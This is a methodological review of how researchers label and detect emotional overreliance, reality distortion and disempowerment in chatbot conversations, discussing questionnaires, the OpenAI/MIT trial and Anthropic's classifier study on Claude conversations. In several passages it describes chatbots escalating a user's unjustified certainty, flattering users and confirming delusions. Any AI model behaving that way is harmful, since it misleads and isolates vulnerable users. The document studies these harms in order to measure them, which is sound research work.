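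The same person can move in and out of role-play, so comparing groups of people isn't enough. Researchers could interview users about matched lines from inside and outside a story. If "don't ever leave me" reflects real attachment in 60% of the ordinary messages that contain it but 10% of the vampire romances that do, the code does not mean the same thing in both. Coders could mark role-play separately and use different rules for it, or the team could limit its claims to ordinary conversation. Excluding all stories would make the comparison cleaner but miss people whose dependence consists mainly of a continuing romance with a character.

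### Fixing the baseline for drifting framing

A measure of drift needs a starting point. If raters use the chatbot's first reply, a conversation that begins with unjustified certainty and stays there shows no drift at all. If they use the user's first message, a chatbot can appear to drift merely by correcting an exaggeration. A better measure compares the change in framing with the change that new evidence would justify:

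drift = (certainty at the end − certainty at the start) − justified change

The chatbot in Owen's conversation might go from 3 to 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 with no new evidence, which is a drift of 6. If Owen had found the login record and it justified an increase of 5, the drift would be 1. The first reply needs a separate accuracy check, because a chatbot that was wrong from the beginning can still have a drift of zero.

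The five sources apply here too. The codebook's content should include drift towards doubt, such as when a chatbot gradually starts to treat a well-established fact as one opinion among many. To test response processes, researchers could give raters the same turns in a different order. If the drift scores hardly change, the raters are reacting to how alarming the conversation is rather than to how it develops. Internal consistency across turns would be a poor test because it counts drift as error.

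The scores should also measure something distinct from flattery and the seriousness of the topic, which is hard if raters tend to swap neighbouring labels, as they did in the ChatGPT audit. Measuring how Owen's certainty changed over the conversation would add useful evidence, but this change would probably correlate only moderately with the scores, because users can ignore a chatbot's framing. As for consequences, a chatbot trained on a label that penalised every increase in certainty might learn to keep saying "this is possible, but" even after Owen had produced the login record.

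### Validity theory in AI evaluation

Jacobs and Wallach brought this theory to computer scientists through work on algorithmic fairness. They argued that many disputes about unfair systems are really disputes about whether a measurement matches the construct it names. Researchers have since applied the same ideas to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes calls in a growing literature for developers to justify inferring mathematical ability from a score on mathematics questions.

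Kearns found that when researchers used standard psychological models to extract general capabilities from many benchmark results, the main factor was largely a proxy for the size of the AI model. In his alternative model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, which also contain measurement error. This model fitted the data better and predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately. A "dependence factor" extracted from code counts could similarly be mainly a proxy for the length of the chat, so researchers should check for this.

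Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with one another much as theory predicted, which is some convergent evidence. But they did not match what the models did in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and for sexism and racism some of the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative. Agreement among the questionnaires was weak evidence of validity because they all used the same method. Agreement about dependence between two LLM judges that read the same transcripts is similarly weak evidence about users' lives.

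In those studies, the language model was the subject of the test. For dependence labels, it is usually a tool for assessing the user or the conversation. Lin argues that stronger claims should require more evidence. Using a model to sort text requires evidence that it is accurate against a suitable standard and that its results stay stable when the prompt changes, whereas claiming that a model has anxiety requires far more. The label "user says they tried to stop" is close to sorting text, but "unhealthily dependent user" is a psychological claim about a person, even if the same software assigns both labels.

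Reviews suggest that researchers often skip this step. Lin concludes that many psychological studies of language models do not explicitly draw on psychometrics or causal inference theory, and instead rely on face validity, the impression that a measure looks right. Conversation labels are especially prone to this mistake because readers can easily see dependence in a transcript already marked "dependent".

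### Validation while models keep changing

A practical objection is that developers replace their models faster than anyone could complete such a programme. A study that follows users for six months may outlast the chatbot they used. Ye and colleagues list rapid development as one reason fixed benchmarks become obsolete. A team that waited for every kind of evidence might never publish a usable label.

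Much of the evidence concerns people, however, and would still hold for a new model. A new release doesn't change what compulsion means or whether a loneliness questionnaire works, but it may change how chatbots write and how users respond, so the team should repeat the work that depends on those. It could keep a fixed set of conversations with known questionnaire results, run any new LLM judge on them, and collect perhaps 100 conversations with the new chatbot to check that the labels still relate to the questionnaire in the same way. That sample could detect only a large change. Lin also advises researchers to record the exact model version and date, because providers sometimes update models without notice.

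Messick's view of validity allows for this, since he regards validation as a continuing process and doesn't require any single form of evidence if the overall argument is strong enough. But testing whether a label predicts isolation six months later takes six months, and simulated users can't substitute for real ones. Until then, a team can give its labels narrower names. Lin recommends naming constructs cautiously and renaming those that fail validation. A transcript can already support the label "says the chatbot is their only confidant," and a company could act on it, for example by having the chatbot ask about the user's friends, without first deciding that the user is dependent.

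## Questionnaires and trials that check labels against users' lives

Raters can confirm from a transcript that a user called the chatbot their only confidant. To learn whether such users are lonelier or see fewer friends than other people, researchers need information from outside the chat, which so far they have mostly obtained by asking the users. If transcript labels correlated with questionnaire answers, that would be convergent evidence that the labels are valid, but few studies have collected both from the same people.

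### What the questionnaires ask

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in 2025, one of ordinary ChatGPT use and one a randomized trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe the trial, which measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Scale | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, eight items | 1–4 | Whether people are around the user but not "with" them |
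| Socialization | Lubben Social Network Scale, six items | 0–5 | How many friends the user has seen or heard from in the past week |
| Emotional dependence | Five items adapted from a scale about dependence on people | 1–5 | Whether losing the chatbot would be unbearable |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | 1–5 | Whether the user has tried and failed to cut down |

Much of this rarely appears in a chat. Ruth's transcript contains only declined invitations, but if she sees the same friends at work every day, her socialization score would reflect that. The problematic-use items also cover lost sleep, lost interest in other activities, and lying to family or therapists about how much one uses the chatbot.

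LLM-D12, a 12-item questionnaire that Yankouskaya and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures two kinds of dependency on a language model. Instrumental dependency is reliance on the model for tasks, while relationship dependency is emotional. Someone who cannot choose a meal without asking an assistant might score high on instrumental dependency and low on relationship dependency. A valid label for emotional overreliance should therefore correlate mainly with relationship dependency.

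*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports that people's answers to the translated LLM-D12 fall into these two groups, and that their scores were unrelated to how much they enjoy effortful thinking. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) supports the same division, but one relationship item worked so poorly that the researchers considered it a candidate for removal. The instrumental items had loadings of 0.66 to 0.80, meaning that each correlated this strongly with the factor it was meant to measure. For six items, loadings in that range imply a reliability between 0.82 and 0.91. This reliability describes how consistently people answer similar items on one occasion, not whether they would score the same a month later.

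A high score doesn't necessarily indicate harm, though. One relationship item, with a loading of 0.82, concerns whether the model adds to the user's social life. A user who uses it to plan dinners could truthfully agree.

### Classifiers and survey answers on ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to classify more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Five broad classifiers covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and potential dependence. If a conversation triggered one of these, the model then applied related classifiers from a set of 20 more specific ones, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name. The classifier for preferring the chatbot to people includes the example "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends", which is almost what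 Ruth wrote.

The team regards the classifiers' results as descriptive statistics about groups of users, not precise labels for single conversations. It tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and published no accuracy figures, so the main published evidence that the classifiers work is a comparison with a survey.

In November 2024, 4,076 people answered 11 questions in a pop-up on ChatGPT's website. A random sample of people who used its Advanced Voice Mode supplied 2,333 of them. The other 1,743 were "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most messages in that mode. For about 400 people, Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and classifier results from mostly English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, along with the specific ones for affection, seeking support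 and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. The researchers show this in charts but give no correlation coefficient.

The comparison suggests that the classifiers detect how users feel about ChatGPT, but it is much weaker evidence about harm, because the affectionate retired teacher might also call the chatbot a friend. A few survey questions came closer to measuring dependence, such as whether the user would be upset to lose access, but the survey had no questions about loneliness or how many friends a person sees. The classifiers also covered only voice conversations, while people may have been thinking of their typed chats when they answered, which probably weakened the relationship between the classifiers' labels and the survey answers.

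The researchers also followed about 6,000 power users over three months. For those with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a line to each user's daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed a clear rise. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives, such as a breakup, had caused it.

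### A four-week trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people in a trial, of whom 981 completed it and met its requirements. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, making nine groups. Participants agreed to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, although one person averaged almost 28 minutes.

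People who chatted longer had slightly worse outcomes. The table gives the difference in final score associated with one standard deviation more daily use, adjusted for the earlier score. The last column comes from a model that uses all the weekly scores and accounts for repeated measurements of the same person.

| Outcome | Average at first measurement | Regression on final scores | Repeated-measures model |
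|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialization (0–5) | 3.23 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

Even the largest of these differences, a rise of 0.11 in emotional dependence, is small. It corresponds to about half the participants moving up one step on one of the five items. It also isn't a causal effect, because participants decided how long to chat beyond the minimum, and lonelier people may have chosen to chat more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the small average declines in loneliness and socialization were due to ChatGPT or to something else, such as the holidays.

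The p-values for the regression on final scores are probably too small. Its table lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, about as many as there would be if each participant had been counted five times. In that regression, the voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than the text group. In the repeated-measures model, those differences were not statistically significant, but the associations with daily use were.

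Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations and compared the results with the participants' first questionnaires. People who were lonelier or less social at the start showed more emotional cues in their chats, but there was no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use. This comparison is the closest either study comes to testing whether the labels capture dependence, and the result is discouraging.

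However, the test was not sensitive. Average dependence and problematic use were near the bottom of their scales, so there were few dependent people to detect. The researchers had also chosen the topics for about two-thirds of the participants. In the group assigned personal prompts, the classifiers were partly detecting the assignment, because prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory" triggered more of them. People in this group did not become more dependent than those who chose their own topics.

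The heaviest users did both trigger more classifiers and report more dependence, but they also had longer conversations. One flagged message was enough to flag a conversation, so length alone could produce more flags. Phang and colleagues tested this with an adjusted score:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of messages the classifier checked, *m* is the number it flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The score is the probability that a random sample of K messages contains at least one flagged message. If the classifier flags one message out of 100 and K is 10, the conversation scores 0.10 instead of 1. With this adjustment, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others, but the overall pattern was similar.

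The trial also shows that comparing voice and text conversations on the platform can mislead. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text, but when researchers assigned the mode at random, text produced the most emotional cues. People who want emotional contact apparently choose voice, so the platform data partly reflected who used each mode.

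Neither paper reports a correlation between participants' classifier results and their later changes in loneliness or dependence. Fang and colleagues describe behaviours that might identify vulnerable users, but they derived these mainly by comparing the experimental groups.

### Companion users who donated their chats

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chats. The study's three measures of companionship gave very different results. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when describing their chatbot. Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

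The last figure may be unreliable. The paper also reports that only 47.8% of people who had not chosen companionship as their main use had such a conversation. Both percentages could be correct only if about 86% of the donors had chosen companionship, compared with 11.8% of the whole sample. The label is also broad. It can include romantic role-play, which appeared in 68.0% of donated sessions, so it is closer to a measure of social conversation than of dependence.

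People who named companionship as their main use reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25) and tended to have smaller social networks (coefficient −0.03). When Zhang and colleagues instead used the share of companionship sessions in the donated chats, its association with network size was 0.00. The confidence interval of −0.12 to 0.12 does not rule out an association as strong as the one for self-reported use. More intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being in this sample, which is another reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of harm.

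The companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues labelled could provide a more direct test. They came from a survey in which Hwang and colleagues asked 303 Replika and Character.AI users how attached they were to the chatbot and how intense the relationship was. Of those users, 167 agreed to donate their data, and the labelled transcripts cover 110 people. Correlating the reliance codes with the survey answers would show whether people who seem attached in their chats also describe themselves that way. The harm codes would be harder to test because they were so rare and because the attachment questions do not measure harm.

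The voice-agent study by Sumida and colleagues also has transcripts and ratings from the same people, but none of the ratings concern dependence. The best predictor of a participant's rating was often their rating from the previous session. Loneliness was similarly stable in the ChatGPT trial, where each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted an extra 0.88 points at the end. A label could therefore correlate with later loneliness without predicting it any better than an earlier questionnaire does.

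### Why a correlation may look weak

Random error in either measure makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of label × reliability of questionnaire)

Random errors in the labels and questionnaire scores increase the spread of each without making them vary together, so the observed correlation is weaker than the true one. With a label reliability of 0.4, a questionnaire reliability of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28.

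A researcher who observes 0.28 cannot work backwards without knowing the reliabilities, since several situations produce the same number:

| True correlation | Reliability of label | Reliability of questionnaire | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

The raters are inconsistent in the first row, and the questionnaire is inconsistent in the second. In the third, both measures are reliable but only weakly correlated. The label might mostly detect warmth, the questionnaire might measure the wrong thing, or what people write to a chatbot might have little to do with the rest of their lives. There may also be no link, since chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero in about 5% of studies of 50 people.

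More raters would help separate these explanations. Averaging six raters would raise the label's reliability in the first row from 0.4 to 0.8, and the expected correlation from 0.28 to 0.40. If the observed correlation stays at 0.28 in a large sample, disagreement between raters was probably not the main problem.

Attenuation also means that studies require more participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, researchers need about 29 people if it is 0.5 and about 96 if it is 0.28. Correcting the observed correlation for unreliability gives an estimate of the true one, but it also widens the confidence interval. With 110 people and an observed correlation of 0.28, the interval goes from roughly 0.10–0.45 to 0.18–0.79.

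The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If someone writes gloomy messages and fills in the questionnaire on the same day of a bad week, both scores will be too high, and the observed correlation may be stronger than the true one.

A yes/no label for a rare harm can also correlate weakly with a questionnaire even when the users it flags score much higher. Suppose dependence in the chat and dependence in a questionnaire correlate at 0.5, both are normally distributed and measured without error, and the label flags the top 2% of users. The correlation between the label and the questionnaire is then only 0.17, because the label discards the differences among the other 98%. Yet the flagged users score about 1.2 standard deviations higher on the questionnaire than everyone else. For a rare harm, researchers should report that difference alongside the correlation, or readers may dismiss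 a useful label.

### Users who do not see the harm

So far we have treated the questionnaire's errors as random, but people may also misjudge themselves in a consistent direction. Suppose a perfect label flags 20 dependent users, and 10 of them deny on the questionnaire that they are dependent. Half of the flags will then look like false alarms. If the team revises its codebook to match the questionnaire, it will stop flagging dependent users who don't recognize their dependence.

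Delusions make this worse. By the end of his conversation, Owen might report that the chatbot had helped him see what his colleague was doing, and he would probably have given most of its replies a thumbs-up. Asking him whether his beliefs had become less accurate would be pointless, but his answers about sleep or recent contact with friends could still be useful because they don't depend on whether he is right about his colleague.

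Questionnaire items vary widely in how much insight they require. People have to diagnose themselves to answer "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot," but they mostly need memory to say how many relatives they have heard from. Other items depend on honesty. One is about hiding chatbot use from family, and someone who does that may hide it from researchers too. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always answer accurately or truthfully.

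Transcripts and questionnaires are also less independent than they seem, because the same user writes the messages and fills in the answers. An expressive person may tell the chatbot "I'm addicted to you" and then tick the matching box, while an equally dependent but reserved person may do neither. The two measures would agree in both cases but miss the second person's dependence.

Researchers can also use transcripts to correct some self-reports. *RealCompanion* (2026) collected companion chats from ten people over 430 participant-days, and the companion started the exchange on 217 of those days. A user who reports talking to a chatbot every day may be answering its messages rather than seeking it out. This difference matters when measuring compulsive return. But transcripts leave out a lot about the person. In the same data, 91.9% of the profile fields for demographic facts remained empty,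 compared with 26.1% of the other fields.

### Evidence from months, relatives and medical records

The OpenAI and MIT papers both warn that 28 days may be too short for changes in well-being to appear. Following people for six months or a year would show whether labels from the first month predict later isolation among people who started out equally lonely. Repeated measurements could also help show whether loneliness or signs of dependence come first. If loneliness usually rises first, the label may be detecting lonely people who turn to chatbots for company.

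To check labels against users' lives, researchers have to measure the important outcomes from the start. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up survey of Character.AI users, links sustained companionship use to lower well-being through less contact with people. But only the follow-up included the question about time spent with others in person, so the study cannot show that this time had decreased.

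Relatives and friends could describe changes that users don't notice or won't admit. Ruth's friend knows that Ruth has stopped coming to dinner. A partner may know that Owen now sits up at night rereading old emails. Neither the platform analysis nor the trial included such reports. These reports would have their own bias, because a partner who dislikes the chatbot may blame it for an existing problem, and a friend sees only part of someone's life. The most isolated users may have nobody to nominate, so excluding anyone without a second report would remove some of the people who matter most to the study.

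Asking a relative about specific events would be more useful than asking whether the user is "dependent". Researchers could ask how often the relative and the user met last month, who cancelled plans, and whether the user had mentioned the chatbot. The relative should answer without seeing the transcript, and the raters should label it without seeing the relative's answers, so that the answers and labels don't influence each other.

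Medical records could show serious outcomes, such as a hospital admission for psychosis, and give dates that researchers can compare with the chats. They would miss most people who become lonelier or lose confidence in their own decisions, since few of them see a doctor about it. A diagnosis may also rest partly on what the patient said, and the record won't mention chatbots if the doctor never asked about them.

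Such outcomes are also rare. If one user in 1,000 were admitted to hospital each year, following 5,000 users for a year would yield about five cases. It would be more efficient to start with people who have been admitted, ask permission to study their earlier chats, and compare these with chats from similar users who were not admitted. Raters would need to label both sets without knowing which was which, using only messages from before the admission.

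## Detectors built and tested on human labels

Researchers can learn about a few thousand users at most from interviews, relatives and medical records. To count a harm across millions of conversations, or to respond while someone is still chatting, they need a detector. They usually judge it by comparing its output with human labels. When the harm is rare, a detector can agree well with those labels and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common the harm is.

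### Seven scales and 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used language models to look for disempowerment potential in 1,499,397 conversations, a random sample from one week of consumer use of Claude in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical tasks, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales concern the potential for harm, and the other four concern circumstances that may make harm more likely. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the authors, lists these rates in its summary of the study:

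| Scale | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
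| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the chatbot as a master or deity | 1 in 3,900 |

The rate for severe reality distortion potential is 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations in the sample.

Opus 4.5 rated whole conversations, so a pattern like Owen's can count even though no single reply shows it. In a similar case, which the instructions give as an example of a "moderate" rating, a user suspects a neighbour of spying through a smart TV, and the chatbot agrees that this is possible and recommends unplugging the TV. A "severe" rating requires more, such as explicit confirmation of a delusional belief. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the end of Owen's conversation is severe, and the 0.076% depends on how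 Opus 4.5 separated severe cases from moderate ones.

### One labeller and 50 conversations

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model's rating matched this person's in 74.29% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96.29%.

The second percentage is less impressive than it looks, because two people picking among four levels at random would agree exactly 25% of the time and within one level 62.5% of the time. Chance agreement can be higher when some levels are more common than others. A rater who marked everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Opus 4.5 probably did much better than that, because the researchers had included extra conversations that earlier classifiers predicted to be severe. But they report only the two percentages, not a weighted kappa, which would have measured agreement beyond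 chance.

Agreement within one level also doesn't measure how well Opus 4.5 separates severe conversations from moderate ones, and the headline figure of 0.076% depends on that distinction. If Opus 4.5 rates a conversation severe and a person rates it moderate, they count as agreeing, but the conversation is still included in the 0.076%. Opus 4.5 rated about 1 in 245 conversations as moderate for reality distortion potential, more than five times as many as it rated severe. If one in ten truly moderate conversations were rated severe, these would make up more than half of the severe total.

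Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the labeller exactly slightly more often than Opus 4.5 did (75.71% of the time), but it was off by two or more levels in 34 of the 350 ratings, compared with 13 for Opus 4.5. Sharma and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 for this reason, which is sensible if large errors are the main concern.

With only one labeller, there is no human agreement rate to compare with Opus 4.5's 74.29%. That result is as good as anyone could expect if a second person would also have matched the labeller about 75% of the time, but poor if they would have matched 95% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable behaviour by chatbots, avoids this problem by giving each of 90 replies to two of six annotators. Kappa was 0.71 between the annotators and the LLM judge and 0.76 between the annotators themselves, so the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each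 other.

The rating instructions may also reflect one person's standard. While developing them, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 question a researcher about invented examples until the boundaries between levels seemed clear. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers would probably have given different answers.

The 50 conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The team selected them by predicted severity, so the set is poorly suited to finding severe cases that the classifiers miss. The screening model removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any scale, but this check has a similar limitation because no person verified those ratings.

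Sharma and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the classifiers as imperfect and the results as a broad picture rather than a precise estimate of prevalence. They also warn that the data cover only Claude, that each conversation is rated in isolation, and that automated summaries of groups of conversations were not always faithful to the transcripts.

In their own results, the authority projection scale also flagged users who made the chatbot call *them* "Master", although it was meant to identify users who submit to the chatbot. This reversed relationship was the second most common type among the flagged conversations. Authority projection is also the only scale on which severe cases outnumber moderate ones (about 1 in 3,900 against 1 in 8,500). Words such as "Master" may have triggered the highest rating regardless of who was submitting to whom.

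The comparisons between topics are more convincing than the absolute rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. False alarms could explain this gap only if they were far more common in personal conversations, which is possible because those conversations contain more emotional language.

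### Three raters in an earlier study

Anthropic had previously used a language model to sort a sample of 4.5 million conversations by type, such as counselling, coaching and companionship. Its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes the validation. In two pilots on public chat data, the researchers revised the definitions until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. They merged counselling with psychotherapy because the two overlapped, and allowed several topics per conversation because people could not agree on one.

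Three raters then labelled 11 conversations independently, discussed their differences and labelled 100 more. Their agreement with Claude was 93.9% on whether a conversation was mainly a request to create content, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 84.3% on the type of conversation.

This check used more people than the disempowerment study and included a calibration round, but Anthropic published only the agreement between people and Claude, not the agreement among the three people. Anthropic also did not correct the percentages for chance agreement. If Claude pushed back in 10% of these conversations, a detector that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the real detector. The labels were also easier to assign, because deciding whether someone wants coaching requires less judgement than deciding whether a chatbot has distorted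 that person's view of reality.

### When harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones

Three rates describe a yes/no detector. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the harm is.

Suppose that severe reality distortion potential really occurs in 0.076% of conversations, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Few human raters could match that specificity. In a million conversations, the detector would produce these results:

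| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 999 | 1,683 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 998,241 | 998,317 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

The detector reports a prevalence of about 0.17%, more than twice the true figure, and only 41% of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are more than a thousand harmless conversations for every harmful one.

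Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content is violating, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. A sensitivity of 90% lowers the estimate by only a tenth, so missed cases distort it much less. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

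The screening step in the disempowerment study reduces false alarms, because conversations that the first model removes cannot be flagged later. But 110,233 conversations remained, and if Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of them as severe for reality distortion potential, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms, nearly as many as the 1,140 severe cases in the study.

A test on 50 conversations cannot rule this out. When a detector makes no mistakes on *n* harmless conversations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). Even if all 50 test conversations had been harmless and Opus 4.5 had rated none of them severe, its false positive rate could have been as high as 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless conversations without a mistake.

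### Correcting a prevalence estimate

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can work backwards from the share of conversations it flags. Flags come from harmful conversations that the detector catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for prevalence, which gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

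prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, this is (0.00168 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which returns the true rate of 0.076%.

The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to flag evidence of substance misuse in 2,977 British police incident logs. The model flagged 12.8% of the logs. A correction of this kind, based on human review of a sample of the model's decisions, reduced the estimate to 5.0%, with a confidence interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

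Sharma and colleagues did not publish a sensitivity or specificity for severe cases, so nobody can correct the 0.076% with confidence. Trying out different error rates shows how much they matter:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.073% | 87% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.132% | 87% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.029% | 34% |
| 90% | 99.90% | Below zero | None |

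The last row is impossible because a detector with that specificity would flag about 0.1% of conversations even if none were harmful. The whole process must therefore have a specificity above roughly 99.92%. Within the remaining range, changing the specificity by 0.04 percentage points changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

Because of this sensitivity to tiny errors, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that a corrected count is meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had picked out, where the condition was about a thousand times more common. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge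 Estimation*, 2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected figure and suggests ways to divide the labelling budget to narrow that interval.

If the detector flags nothing, no formula can recover the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that checked automated transaction agents over several turns, and found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper concludes that when sensitivity is this low, a reported failure rate near zero gives no information about the true rate.

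The most useful extra check for the disempowerment study would be to have several people read a few hundred of the conversations rated severe. If they agreed with 60% of the ratings, the confirmed rate would be about 0.046%, and the researchers would not need a separate estimate of specificity. But Anthropic's privacy rules did not allow people to read the sampled conversations, and error rates measured on feedback data may not apply to ordinary use. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing their validation sample from the same stream as the content they measure. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users for permission to have people read their conversations.

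Missed cases are harder to count. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) had clinicians review 600 random conversations from 20,000 with a mental health chatbot to set an upper limit on the rate of failures the software missed. The clinicians did not know how the software had classified the conversations. If a review of 600 conversations finds no missed cases, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.5%. That is useful for a fairly common problem, but it is more than six times the 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential. Lowering the limit to that rate would require nearly 4,000 random conversations with no missed cases.

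### Detectors for emotional overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each of the 14 reliance behaviours in their taxonomy. Human coders had reached a median alpha of 0.73 on these behaviours. Each detector was a prompted language model (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 or GLM 4.7) that decided whether one user message showed the behaviour, given up to five messages before it and five after. A detector running during a chat would not have the later messages.

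The test sets contained four negative messages for every positive one. Half of the negatives showed a different reliance behaviour, which made them hard to tell apart from the positives, and half showed none. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 for the behaviour was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 for "yes" and "no" was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one setup that met both conditions:

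| Behaviour | Messages in the data | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 0.848 |
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 0.700 |
| Lets the chatbot judge emotional matters | 87 | 0.931 |
| Claims an exclusive bond | 16 | 0.957 |
| Says the chatbot relieves loneliness | 7 | 1.000 |
| Says there is less need to talk to others | 5 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 0 |

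These are the best results from 18 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting, plus majority votes among the models. Choosing the best results on the same messages used for scoring somewhat inflates them, especially for behaviours with few examples.

For the two rarest behaviours, every setup had zero recall. The highest average F1 was 0.444, the same score a detector would get on these test sets by always answering "no". There was only one example of compulsive return, so recall could only be 0% or 100%, and the result is weak evidence about whether language models can recognise it. But both behaviours are close to the core of overreliance, and an automatic count using these detectors would have found no cases of either.

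The ratio of one positive to four negatives let the researchers compare behaviours fairly, and they caution that precision would be different in ordinary chats. The full data contain 12,726 user messages, so the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a detector has 90% precision and 90% recall on a test set. It then wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives. Applied to all the messages, it would do much worse:

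| Behaviour | Natural prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 4.8% | 547 | 303 | 64% |
| Relies on the chatbot for emotional support | 1.4% | 160 | 314 | 34% |
| Lets the chatbot judge emotional matters | 0.7% | 78 | 316 | 20% |
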